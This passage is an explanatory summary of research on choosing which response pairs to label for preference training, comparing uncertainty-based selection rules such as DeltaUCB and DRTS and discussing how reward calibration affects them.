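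Picking the most uncertain pair was worse than picking at random for training the language model. For the reward model it was slightly better, but the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The rules that did well on both tasks were designed to pick pairs with a large difference in quality. With DeltaUCB or DRTS, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs.

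Melikidze and colleagues explain that a pair with a clearly better response gives a less noisy training signal than two similar responses. The rule that judges all 30 responses supports this, since it does well without uncertainty estimates. Uncertainty helps DeltaUCB and DRTS find such pairs with only two judgements by leading them to try responses that might be much better or worse than currently estimated. A large difference between responses can still be harmful if the pairs lack variety. The rule that always compares the same two Qwen3 models gave the best language model but by far the worst reward model, and it did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two other training methods.

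DeltaUCB does not need calibrated probabilities. It looks for the pair with the highest value of

σ(upper reward of one response − lower reward of the other)

and since σ preserves order, it only has to find the largest difference inside the brackets. Multiplying all rewards and interval limits by the same positive number would not change its choice. The same holds for DRTS, which compares rewards drawn from each response's estimated distribution. Both rules do depend on how wide the intervals are relative to the reward gaps. If the intervals are much too wide, the choice reflects mostly uncertainty, and if they are much too narrow, the rule has little reason to try unfamiliar responses.

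Temperature scaling could, however, change which pairs are sent for labelling by the rule that picks the widest probability range, because that rule subtracts one probability from another. Suppose the possible reward gaps run from 0 to 2 for one pair and from 1 to 5 for another (author's example). The probability ranges are 50–88% and 73–99%, so the rule picks the first pair. Dividing all the rewards and interval limits by four would change the ranges to 50–62% and 56–78%, and the rule would pick the second. The rule's poor results might partly reflect a badly scaled reward model, but the advantage of pairs with a clear difference in quality suggests that better calibration alone would not have made it the best rule.

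These results also limit what we can infer from a ranking score about the choice of training pairs. The score is higher when a model is confident in correct predictions, whereas DeltaUCB and DRTS benefit from intervals that help identify responses of very high or very low quality. Melikidze and colleagues leave other uncertainty estimators to future work. Testing the four methods from *RewardUQ* in their system with the same selection rule would show whether the method with the highest ranking score also finds the most useful pairs.
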